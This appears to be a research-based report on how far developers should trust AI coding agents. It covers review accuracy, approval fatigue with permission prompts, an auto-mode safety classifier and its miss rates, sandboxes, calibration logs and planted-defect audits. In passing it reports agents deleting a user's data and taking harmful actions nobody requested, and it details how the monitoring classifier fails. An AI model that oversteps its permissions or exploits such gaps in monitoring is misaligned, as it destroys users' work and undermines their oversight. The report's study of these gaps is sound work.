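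These models may be better reviewers than the table suggests. The stricter tests come from the official fix and sometimes check details that the original request never mentioned. Opus 5.5 checked the 55 wrong patches for this problem and judged that the request clearly required the tested behaviour in only six cases and did not require it in 32. Another 14 were unclear, and three did not fail any test. A reviewer who accepts a patch that does everything requested has arguably made no mistake. Removing those 32 leaves 23 wrong patches, too few to show whether extra effort helps any of the three models.

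Familiarity with Django may also have affected the results. Given only the text of each request, Opus 5.5 could reproduce 67% of the official fix's changed lines that weren't already in the request, so it had probably seen many of the fixes in training. It accepted 71% of the wrong patches in reviews where its memory of the fix seemed decisive, compared with 46% in the rest, though the patches in the first group could simply have been harder to judge. No model will have seen the official fix for a company's private code, so these rates may not apply there. Two of the three researchers also work for Trust My Bot, whose product has an AI review every change, though their results don't make AI review look good.

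Two differences between the studies may explain why Opus 5.5 accepted 45% of wrong patches in the Django study, while Opus 5 found 72% of bugs for Yang and colleagues. Every wrong patch in the Django study had already passed one set of tests, which removes the more obvious faults. The reviewer also had to give a verdict, whereas in the bug benchmark a bug counted as found if any of five comments contained a correct suspicion, with no penalty for the other four.

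Finding a bug helps only if somebody fixes it. Zhong, Noei and colleagues found that developers adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions, compared with 56.5% of human reviewers'. Their data end in November 2025, so many of the suggestions came from much weaker models, and developers may have been right to ignore them. Developers who got into the habit of ignoring AI suggestions then may now be ignoring good advice. The AI suggestions they did adopt also added more code and complexity than the human ones. Reviewers are more likely to accept a later wrong revision when the code is complex.

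## What happens to supervision as users approve more and more actions?

Code review comes too late for some of an agent's mistakes. If the agent working on the password change clears the session records in the live database, they are gone before anybody opens a pull request. Many coding agents therefore use permission prompts, which require the user to approve individual actions, such as running a command, before the agent carries them out.

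An important approval request may arrive after dozens of routine ones to run tests or install packages. Anthropic found that each instruction to Claude Code set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes over 100. Not all of these actions need approval, but a developer who approves even half of them makes about five approval decisions per instruction on average. Attention tends to decline over many routine requests, which is known as approval fatigue.

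### How harmless prompts teach people to approve

As an invented example, suppose one prompt in 1,000 would do real damage, and each takes ten seconds to read properly. A developer who reads all 1,000 spends 2.8 hours to catch one bad command. That is worthwhile if the command would have destroyed two days' work, but not if it would have destroyed an hour's. A developer who misjudges this learns little from experience, because in the other 999 cases a careful reader and a careless one get the same result, except that the careless one finishes sooner. By the rule of three, even 300 harmless prompts in a row are compatible with a danger rate of 1%.

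Developers answering approval prompts are usually thinking about something else, and Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in that situation. People also overlook things they seldom find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for target objects in cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Reading a command is a different task, but dangerous commands are probably rarer than one in 100.

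For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default. One interviewee said careful checking defeated the purpose of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

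Developers who review a coding agent's code carefully don't seem to be more careful when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else. The difference could easily be due to chance.

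Developers who knew about the risks didn't supervise agents more closely either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions, but the association remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These figures are all self-reported, so some developers who seemed careful may not have noticed their own lapses.

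### What a 3% rejection rate shows

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks this suggests that many people approve by reflex. That may be right, but the high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness because most requests are probably harmless.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't approve everything. But this comparison can't show how much less attention they pay to permission prompts, because people have more reasons to reject a plan than a request to run the test suite. They may want a different design, and in the sessions Anthropic studied, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

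Approval prompts can also be hard to judge, even when someone reads them closely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run. A plan at least describes what the agent intends to do.

Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Some of these rules cover every Python script. A developer who writes such a rule after approving several harmless scripts is generalizing from past successes to new tasks, and will not see a prompt when a script is different from the ones they approved.

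### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows how supervision varies with experience. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (the work Claude does after one instruction), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

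Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This change would be sensible, since someone who watches the whole job may notice a misunderstanding that no single approval prompt would reveal. The explanation also fits the survey by Salerno and colleagues, in which 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary.

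The less comforting explanation is that oversight gets weaker and the extra interruptions don't make up for it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes, from the same data, that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They still leave 91% of turns alone. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These interventions are useful, but few sound like someone stopping a dangerous command. An interruption can also come too late, since a command can delete a database in a second.

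Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who give agents more autonomy compensate in other ways. Greater autonomy was associated with more frequent approval without close review in 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action they tested. It had no clear association with the use of safeguards in any of 110 combinations. The correlations were modest, and the survey didn't measure how well people monitored agents while the agents worked.

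It is also possible that few individuals changed at all. Anthropic's data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such frequent users may have trusted agents from the start. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. It also notes that manual approval was the default setting, so new users may have approved each step only because they hadn't changed it.

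Researchers can't tell which explanation is right by counting interruptions. Suppose new and experienced users each have 1,000 turns, 20 of which would cause serious harm unless stopped. The new users interrupt 50 turns and the experienced users 90. If 15 of those 90 interruptions stop a harmful turn in time, the experienced users are monitoring well, but if only two do, the other 88 are ordinary steering. Researchers would need to know what each interruption prevented, how much harm had already happened, and how many harmful actions the new users had stopped by denying approval. They would also need to follow the same people over time, on tasks of similar difficulty.

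### One dangerous command among the harmless ones

In August 2026, Anthropic published a more direct test of whether people notice danger in a prompt. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew that it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier, the AI model that reviews actions in auto mode.

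| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode caught 937 (89%). Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but it accounts for only a small part of the failure, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Some testers may already have been in the habit of approving, and others may not have understood the command or cared what happened. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. If it didn't, some of the decline could reflect differences in the people or commands between short and long sessions.

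The testers had little reason to care, because they were not working on their own code and would have lost nothing if a file had been deleted. A developer with a live database open would probably do better than 13.6%, though nobody has measured by how much. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, a week before making it the default on several plans. The test favoured the classifier by using clearly dangerous commands, and it didn't measure false alarms, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

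The gap is so large that auto mode would probably still beat a typical user even if these problems accounted for much of it. But the comparison is with people who mostly click "approve", so it doesn't show that auto mode beats someone who reads each request before approving it.

People stopped a larger share of unwanted actions in a study where those actions were more common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven of them, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. The contrast with Anthropic's poor result in August fits with the research on rare targets, but it doesn't prove that rarity caused that result, because both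 the people and the actions differed.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Of those that used manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used auto mode. Users had chosen their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions. If attempts that auto mode blocked were flagged too, they would have added harmless sessions to the auto mode total and made its rate look lower.

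### How an automated check decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three levels of checking:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, go ahead. So do commands that the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to permit any script.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the developer can review and undo them later.
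3. The classifier examines everything else, including most shell commands. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.

The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it would block the action, it checks the same information again, reasoning step by step. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the second check cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% on a separate set of 52 cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over.

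With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it can be unclear whether someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request has agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Another person might struggle to tell too, but the user who wrote the request can say what they meant.

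The classifier does much worse when requests are deliberately unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an April stress test of auto mode. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that such outside testing found a miss rate as high as 81%, with 36.8% of actions outside the classifier's scope. Anthropic has since changed the classifier, and few real requests are so ambiguous, but the 89% from the August study may not hold for developers who write vague instructions.

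A check that reads only the command can also miss a danger that lies outside the command's text. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean`, which runs whatever clean-up steps a project has defined. It deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, records what changes, and then decides whether to keep the result.

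The researchers compared Caper with auto mode on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool destroyed a file. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the tasks with auto mode and 6.9% with Caper. Caper wrongly blocked 2% of matching tasks whose tools were harmless. The researchers built the tasks to contain the kind of harm Caper looks for, and they ran auto mode with a different company's model as the classifier, so 62.7% is not auto mode's usual failure rate. The test does show that reading commands more strictly wouldn't be enough, because Caper's approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks when it had to decide without seeing the effects.

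### Do people now overtrust the checker?

None of these checks can determine whether the agent's code is correct. The faulty `return sessions[:-1]` is an edit inside the project, so auto mode allows it without running the classifier. It would also pass Caper, because the function does no damage until someone merges it and a customer with a stolen phone changes their password. A developer who relaxes about the code after hearing that auto mode catches 89% of dangerous commands is overgeneralizing from the checker's success, just as developers do from the agent's.

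There is little evidence on whether developers review code less carefully after switching to auto mode, and no study has measured it. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the payroll company Gusto describes returning to manual checks for work on live infrastructure, and one at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does the same for anything that goes out to other teams. Both adjust their checking to the stakes, but Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article.

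Developers can also misread the classifier's record. About 10% of one Gusto team's sessions included a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 25 actions, all harmless, has about a 10% chance of including a block. To tell whether the blocks stopped anything dangerous, the team would have to look at what the classifier blocked.

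People may also give agents more freedom because a checker reviews the agents' actions. In the August study, testers missed 86% of dangerous commands and auto mode missed 11%, about an eighth as many. If auto mode's users let their agents attempt eight times as many dangerous actions, about the same amount of harm would get through as before. Vorwerck says Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Most of that extra work is presumably harmless, so auto mode probably reduces harm overall, but by less than the August figures imply.

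In Yan's experiment, people did not supervise better when a checker sent them only the doubtful cases. A model handled eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven unwanted ones. Participants blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, no better than the group asked to approve every action. The session was too short for much fatigue to build up, so the filter might help more over a working day. In Anthropic's study, however, testers caught only six (5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode had missed.

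### Limits that work when trust is wrong

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files a command can change and which websites or services it can reach. Claude Code offers one for shell commands, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that it isolates both files and network access. Restricted permissions also limit what an agent can do. For example, GitHub's coding agent can save its work to its own branch, a separate line of changes, but can't push directly to a project's main branch.

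Such limits don't depend on anyone judging the agent correctly. Suppose a developer believes there is a 0.1% chance that the agent will wipe a database during a job, when the true chance is 1%. If the agent can reach the live database and repairs would take 40 hours, the expected loss is 24 minutes per job, but the developer thinks it is 2.4 minutes. If the agent can reach only a test copy that takes half an hour to rebuild, the expected loss is 18 seconds, so the developer's tenfold error hardly matters. Replit made this kind of change after its agent deleted Lemkin's data.

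*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that approving actions automatically inside a sandbox is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly. According to Anthropic, each new capability needs configuring, and anything that requires access to the network or the wider machine breaks the isolation. A developer who gets tired of this may loosen the sandbox's restrictions a little each time something fails, much as others stop reading prompts. However, a team can inspect a configuration file, and its limits don't weaken after 50 prompts the way a person's attention can.

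Fixed limits can also hold people to decisions they make when they are thinking clearly. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Someone who means that can block the files in advance rather than rely on noticing the request. But people seem reluctant to set such limits. Yan let a third group set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about.

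For the password change, a team could give the agent a copy of the project and a test database of invented customers, but no password for the live database. The agent could then run any command without logging out real customers. It could still write a function that logs out the wrong device, and the pull request would carry that mistake out of the sandbox.

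## How can a team measure where an agent is reliable?

A sandbox limits the damage from a mistake, but the developer still has to decide how closely to check the password change. That requires estimating how often the agent gets such changes right, and most people have little evidence to go on beyond the fact that the code ran.

O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 506 accounts by researchers of one recent task. Researchers mentioned running the code in 52.8% of the accounts, reading it in 19.4%, a test suite in only 2.8% and a review by another person in 2.0%. Those who reported more kinds of check were no more confident in their verdict on the result. Researchers tended to be more confident in their verdict when they had more confidence in the AI (a correlation of 0.33) and in their own ability to do the task (0.30). They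 may have relied on trust instead of checking, or they may have left checks out of their short written answers.

The survey dates from mid-2025, and most respondents were American academics using ChatGPT, so professional teams with coding agents may do better. AI may not be the cause of the lack of testing, since only 28.7% of these researchers regularly used unit tests.

### Writing the prediction down first

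A team could learn more from the work it already delegates by keeping a log:

1. Sort tasks into a few types according to what could go wrong, such as renaming, fixing bugs and changing login sessions.
2. Before delegating a task, write down the chance that the agent will succeed.
3. Decide in advance what counts as success. For example, the team merged the change, did not revert it within 30 days, and had someone check it who neither gave the instruction nor relied on the agent's tests. Decide too whether a change still counts if a developer had to repair it.
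4. Record every attempt. If an agent succeeds six times, fails twice and leaves two tasks that the developer abandons, its success rate is 60%. Leaving out the abandoned tasks makes it 75%.
5. Compare the predictions with the results, by type.

The prediction has to come first because people's later impressions are unreliable. After doing the work, the developers in METR's study still mistakenly thought AI had saved them time.

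The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how far predictions were from results:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

where p is the predicted chance of success and o is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. Lower is better. Suppose an agent does five renames and five session changes, and all the renames but only one session change succeed.

| Prediction | Six successes | Four failures | Brier score |
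|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every task | 6 × 0.01 | 4 × 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 60% for every task | 6 × 0.16 | 4 × 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 90% for renames, 20% for session changes | 5 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.64 | 4 × 0.04 | 0.085 |

The developer who said 60% was exactly right about the average but scored only slightly better than the 0.25 that anyone gets by always saying 50%. Unlike that developer, the third developer knows which changes to check, and scores far better.

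Prediction scores are hard to compare between teams because easier work produces lower (better) scores. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time, predicting 95% for every task scores about 0.05. It is fairer to compare each team's score with the one it would have got by predicting its own average success rate every time.

### Pooling small numbers

Splitting the log by type leaves few tasks in each. The ranges below assume that every success rate was equally likely at the start, and each has a 90% chance of containing the true rate. (The counts are invented.)

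| Task type | Successes | Observed rate | Plausible range | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renames | 19 of 20 | 95% | 79–98% | 90% |
| Bug fixes | 11 of 15 | 73% | 52–87% | 76% |
| Session changes | 2 of 5 | 40% | 15–73% | 67% |

The pooled estimate combines each type's own record with the overall rate:

(s + k × r) / (n + k)

where s is the number of successes in n tasks of that type and r is the overall rate, here 32 out of 40, or 80%. The number k is how many tasks' worth of weight the overall rate gets. With k at 10, the five session changes count for only a third of their own estimate. After 20 session changes with the same 40% success rate, they would count for two thirds, and the estimate would fall to 53%.

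Pooling makes sense because general ability carries over between tasks, as Ho and colleagues found. But pooling can hide a weakness, so a team should use a small k for types of work that seem very different from the rest. Until the team has more data, it would be safer to check session changes as if the 40% were accurate.

### Tests the agent cannot see

The log is only as accurate as its verdicts, and passing tests can lead to a wrong verdict. The agent's function was wrong but passed all three of its tests. A colleague could write more tests from the original request and keep them where the agent can't access them. A test that put an older laptop session before a newer phone session would have exposed the mistake.

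Extra tests can greatly change benchmark results. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes how Yu and colleagues added tests to SWE-bench and found 345 incorrect patches that had passed the original tests. Even on the version of the benchmark that people had screened, the corrections affected 24.4% of the leaderboard entries.

Hidden tests can also reject good work. When OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, it found flawed tests in 59.4% of them, according to Jarmak. Some tests required a detail that was not in the request. A failed hidden test is a reason to review the change, and the team should correct the log if the test is wrong. The tests also stop being hidden once the agent receives their error messages and tries again, so the log should record the first result.

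### A private set of past issues

A team can also test an agent on tasks the team has already completed. Public benchmarks are a poor substitute, partly because models may have seen the answers in training and partly because the team's own work may be harder. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) reports a test on 43 production tasks from companies' established projects, in which the best of 11 set-ups fully delivered 14.0% of the tasks. With so few tasks, the true figure could plausibly be from 7% to 27%.

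Meta has built private task sets for five groups of its developers. Each task comes from a change the company had merged (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmark Factory*). The agent gets the change's title and summary, and the project as it stood before the change. An AI grader compares the agent's patch with the merged one and scores it out of 100.

Meta's engineers then checked a sample of 30 tasks and judged six of them poor. Of the grader's 58 verdicts on those tasks, they considered five wrong and 13 arguable. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader failed the agent for omitting details that were missing from the task description. A team that copies old issue descriptions into a private set may underestimate its agent for the same reason.

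The pass rates on such a set also depend on choices unrelated to reliability. Meta raised the pass mark for two groups from 60 to 75 because the best model passed too often to allow useful comparisons. For another group, it switched to larger changes that separated the models better. A team can use these sets to find the stronger agent, but a 65% pass rate doesn't mean that the agent will get 65% of next week's tasks right. The team needs its log to estimate how often the agent will succeed on its tasks.

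Even ranking two models takes many tasks. Across all five groups, GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of 552 tasks and the older GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%. In the group with only 42 tasks, GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.4, so a team relying on those 42 could have chosen the weaker model.

One round of Meta's process takes about 480 agent runs, and one of the sets needed five rounds. It might take less work to have an AI write a marking scheme for each old issue, then mark patches against it without running any code. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) proposes this for private projects, but the evidence that the method ranks agents correctly comes from 15 systems on one public benchmark.

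### Auditing accepted changes

Random audits can correct the log for faults that got past the tests and the reviewer. Suppose a log shows 90 successes in 100 session changes. The team picks 20 of the 90 at random, and someone spends an hour checking each one, including on two devices. If two are faulty, the estimated success rate falls from 90% to 81%. With only 20 audits, the true rate could be from about 63% to 87%.

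Random selection matters because auditing only suspicious changes would miss faults in code that looks fine. In *Which bugs are missed in code reviews* (2022), three analysts reviewed 3,261 candidate pull requests from 77 projects and found 224 with bugs that the original reviewers had missed. This shows that audits can find such bugs, but 7% is not a general rate because the researchers had selected the candidates.

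To measure how much time an agent saves, a team has to do some randomly chosen tasks without it, as in METR's trials. Small teams will learn little from this. With 25 tasks, about a tenth as many as in METR's first trial, an agent that made no difference could easily appear to cut the time by a third or increase it by half.

### Planting defects to test the reviewers

Audits show how many bugs got past review, and a team can also test how well reviewers catch bugs by planting some in the code. The idea has been around in software since the 1970s. If a reviewer finds eight of ten planted bugs and 20 real ones, the code probably had about 25 real bugs, provided the planted ones were as hard to find as the real ones.

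Airports have used the method to test baggage screeners. Their X-ray systems add images of guns, knives or bombs to pictures of passengers' bags, record whether the screener notices, and immediately reveal the answer. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners over four years at one airport.

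Screeners who spotted more planted images also did better when testers tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. A screener whose planted-image score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of catching the item. But screeners caught a larger share of planted images than of smuggled items, so the scores are better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real weapons get through. One reason for the gap may be that some planted images are too obvious. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at another European airport rated 600 images and found about a third unrealistic in some way.

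About 100 planted images per screener gave scores with a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences. Once most screeners were catching over 90% of the planted images, reaching that reliability took up to 189 images each. A code reviewer who handles ten pull requests a week, 3% of them with planted defects, would need about seven years to review 100 with planted defects. A company with 20 such reviewers would get nearly 300 results a year, enough to measure the group but not to judge individuals.

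Planting bugs may also make reviewers better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for rare letters among similar shapes. Mixing in extra trials that always contained a target, and showing the answer afterwards, raised detection of the other rare targets from 68.0% to 75.6%. In another experiment, however, students got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the extra trials. If that holds for code, planting bugs with missing error checks won't help reviewers notice a bug that leaves a thief's phone logged in.

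Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets improved detection but caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve detection compared with having two people look.

In code review, researchers have planted defects mainly for one-off experiments. In *First Come First Served* (2022), participants reviewed a change to five files without knowing that two of them contained planted bugs. More recent work tests AI. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) planted defects in 25 of 30 pull requests and wrote down how to recognize each defect before opening the pull request that contained it. In a small test for *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an AI found 10 of 12 planted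 defects, so its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 95%.

No published study seems to have used planted defects to monitor a team's everyday reviews. A team that tried this would have to prevent anyone from merging the defects, and should tell reviewers about the scheme, as the airport did. It could also follow the US Transportation Security Administration, whose *Covert Testing* page describes such tests as a way to find weaknesses in the system, not to catch an officer out.

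### When the record goes out of date

A log describes one agent, with particular settings, on one project. Changing a setting can matter as much as changing the model. In Meta's tests, raising Claude Opus 4.7's reasoning effort from low to high increased its pass rate from 54.4% to 60.6%, slightly more than the improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) warns that an agent's behaviour may change after an update to the model or the software around it. A major change to the project, such as a new login system, can also make old results irrelevant.

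When an agent changes, the team can still use its old results but give them less weight. For example, it could count 40 old results as ten when estimating the new version's success rate, and check the agent's work more closely until new results accumulate. It can also run both versions on the same private tasks. The old version might pass 30 of 40 tasks and the new one 33, because the new one solves five that the old one failed and fails two that the old one solved. Even if the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 45% of the time. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared AI review set-ups on eight cases, and the results would have had to differ on at least six, all in the same direction, to reach the usual standard of statistical significance.

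Whoever marks the results shouldn't know which version produced them. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports an earlier test in which Kwon compared a detailed review prompt with a simple one. The detailed prompt fully identified two of eight known defects, and the simple one none. In a repeat with blind marking, the detailed prompt found six out of 24 and the simple one found five. It is also worth repeating runs, because up to one in six verdicts changed between identical runs in a related test by Shahidi and colleagues.

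The private tasks also become outdated. Jarmak recommends using recent tasks to judge current performance and adding a fixed set only if the team needs to track a trend. The fixed set becomes less trustworthy if developers keep adjusting the agent's instructions until the agent passes.

### Is measuring worth the time?

Nobody seems to have tested whether any of these practices brings developers' trust in a coding agent closer to its reliability. Researchers have evaluated hidden tests and private sets as measures of agents, and planted threats as measures of people. The best evidence about trust is indirect. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people trusted a reliable AI more than an unreliable one only if they learned the correct answers, which a log with independent checks would provide. Keeping such a log for coding agents is still an untested proposal based on reasoning, but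 it is easy to try because it takes only two minutes per task.

Audits take much more time, so they should go where mistakes take a long time to fix. Suppose a team assumes the agent gets 90% of session changes right and skips the checks, then learns from 20 hours of audits that the true rate is 81%. If a check takes one hour and a missed fault takes eight to fix, checking every change from then on saves about half an hour per change, and the team recovers the 20 hours after about 38 more changes. Learning that renames succeed 99% of the time would save about four minutes of needless checking on each, so recovering the same 20 hours would take nearly 300 renames. A team that makes only three session changes a month will probably have a new model before it recovers the time spent on audits, so it would do better to skip them and check every change.

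## Which review tools and displays reduce overtrust?

Checking every change helps only if the reviewer notices what is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants did Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a fault that made the automated checks fail, and sometimes had a fault that the checks missed. Participants readily caught the faults that made a check fail, but they often missed the other faults and were highly confident when they did. Some ran generic checks that revealed nothing, and some saw evidence of the fault but misread it.

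A good review tool would reveal more of the silent faults. Researchers have tried several designs, though mostly on tasks much smaller than a pull request.

### Explanations that are easy to check

Showing an explanation with each answer might reduce overtrust, since a wrong answer should come with bad reasons. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested this on three tasks, with about 100 people in each group. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as the sentence that best supported the answer.

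Explanations did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any task. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. This pattern did not hold for the book reviews, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that explanations like these fail because checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task. They tested the idea in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

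- In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference. In the largest, it reduced over-reliance.
- Written directions ("left, up, right") worked no better than having no explanation.
- When the route changed colour after crossing a wall, none of the 15 participants who saw it accepted a wrong answer.
- People relied on wrong answers less when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

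This fits the earlier calculation, in which an hour-long check was worthwhile only if the agent's success rate was below 87.5%. A display that cuts the check to five minutes makes checking worthwhile at success rates up to about 99%.

But the explanations in the mazes always showed accurately where the AI had gone wrong. An agent that wrote `return sessions[:-1]` would probably explain that the function returns every session except the current one. That describes what the code should do, so the developer still has to read the code to find the mistake. A tool that could mark bugs as reliably as the colour change marked walls could simply reject the code.

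Some researchers suggest that developers review assertions instead of whole programs. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a condition is false. An agent might offer these two for the session function, where `result` is the list that the function returns:

```python
assert len(result) == len(sessions) - 1
assert current not in result
```

The faulty function always passes the first assertion because it returns one fewer session than it received. It fails the second assertion when the current session is the older one. A reviewer who understood this difference could rely on the second assertion to expose the bug.

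However, programmers are not very good at judging assertions. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions with AI-written assertions. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about as well as guessing. Their confidence was about four out of five in both cases. Their ratings of an assertion's completeness correlated only weakly (0.18) with how many bugs it could detect.

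Plain-language comments explaining the assertions did not help overall. Inaccurate comments led to worse judgements than accurate ones, and made programmers more confident than no comment did. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) reports an experiment with 173 programmers in which AI-written comments also influenced how much of the AI's code people adopted, whatever their expertise.

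A tool can show what code does instead of describing it. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023), some of the 17 participants used an editor that displayed the values each line produced as the program ran. In one task, three people without this display accepted code that handled ties wrongly, and nobody with it did. One of the three had relied on a comment that wrongly said the code put ties in alphabetical order. In another task, three people without the display ran out of time before they could validate the AI's suggestions. The groups were so small that these differences could be due to chance.

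For the session function, such a display would show `[laptop]` beside the faulty line when the owner changes the password on the laptop. That makes the mistake obvious, but only if the developer thinks to try a case where the laptop session is older.

### Highlighting doubtful code

A tool could also point reviewers to the code most likely to be wrong. The easiest way is to highlight tokens the model gave a low probability when it wrote them. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) compared this with highlighting tokens that programmers were likely to edit. To find those, the researchers had six programmers correct each piece of code and highlighted whatever at least four of them had changed. Thirty other programmers then did three tasks, one with each kind of highlighting and one with none. Each task started from faulty AI code and lasted up to ten minutes.

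| Highlighting | Tests passed | Average time | Highlighted tokens that people changed | Same tokens changed without highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 9.3 minutes | | |
| Improbable tokens | 30% | 9.6 minutes | 26% | 23% |
| Likely edits | 50% | 8.6 minutes | 65% | 47% |

People worked significantly faster with likely edits highlighted than with improbable tokens highlighted. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

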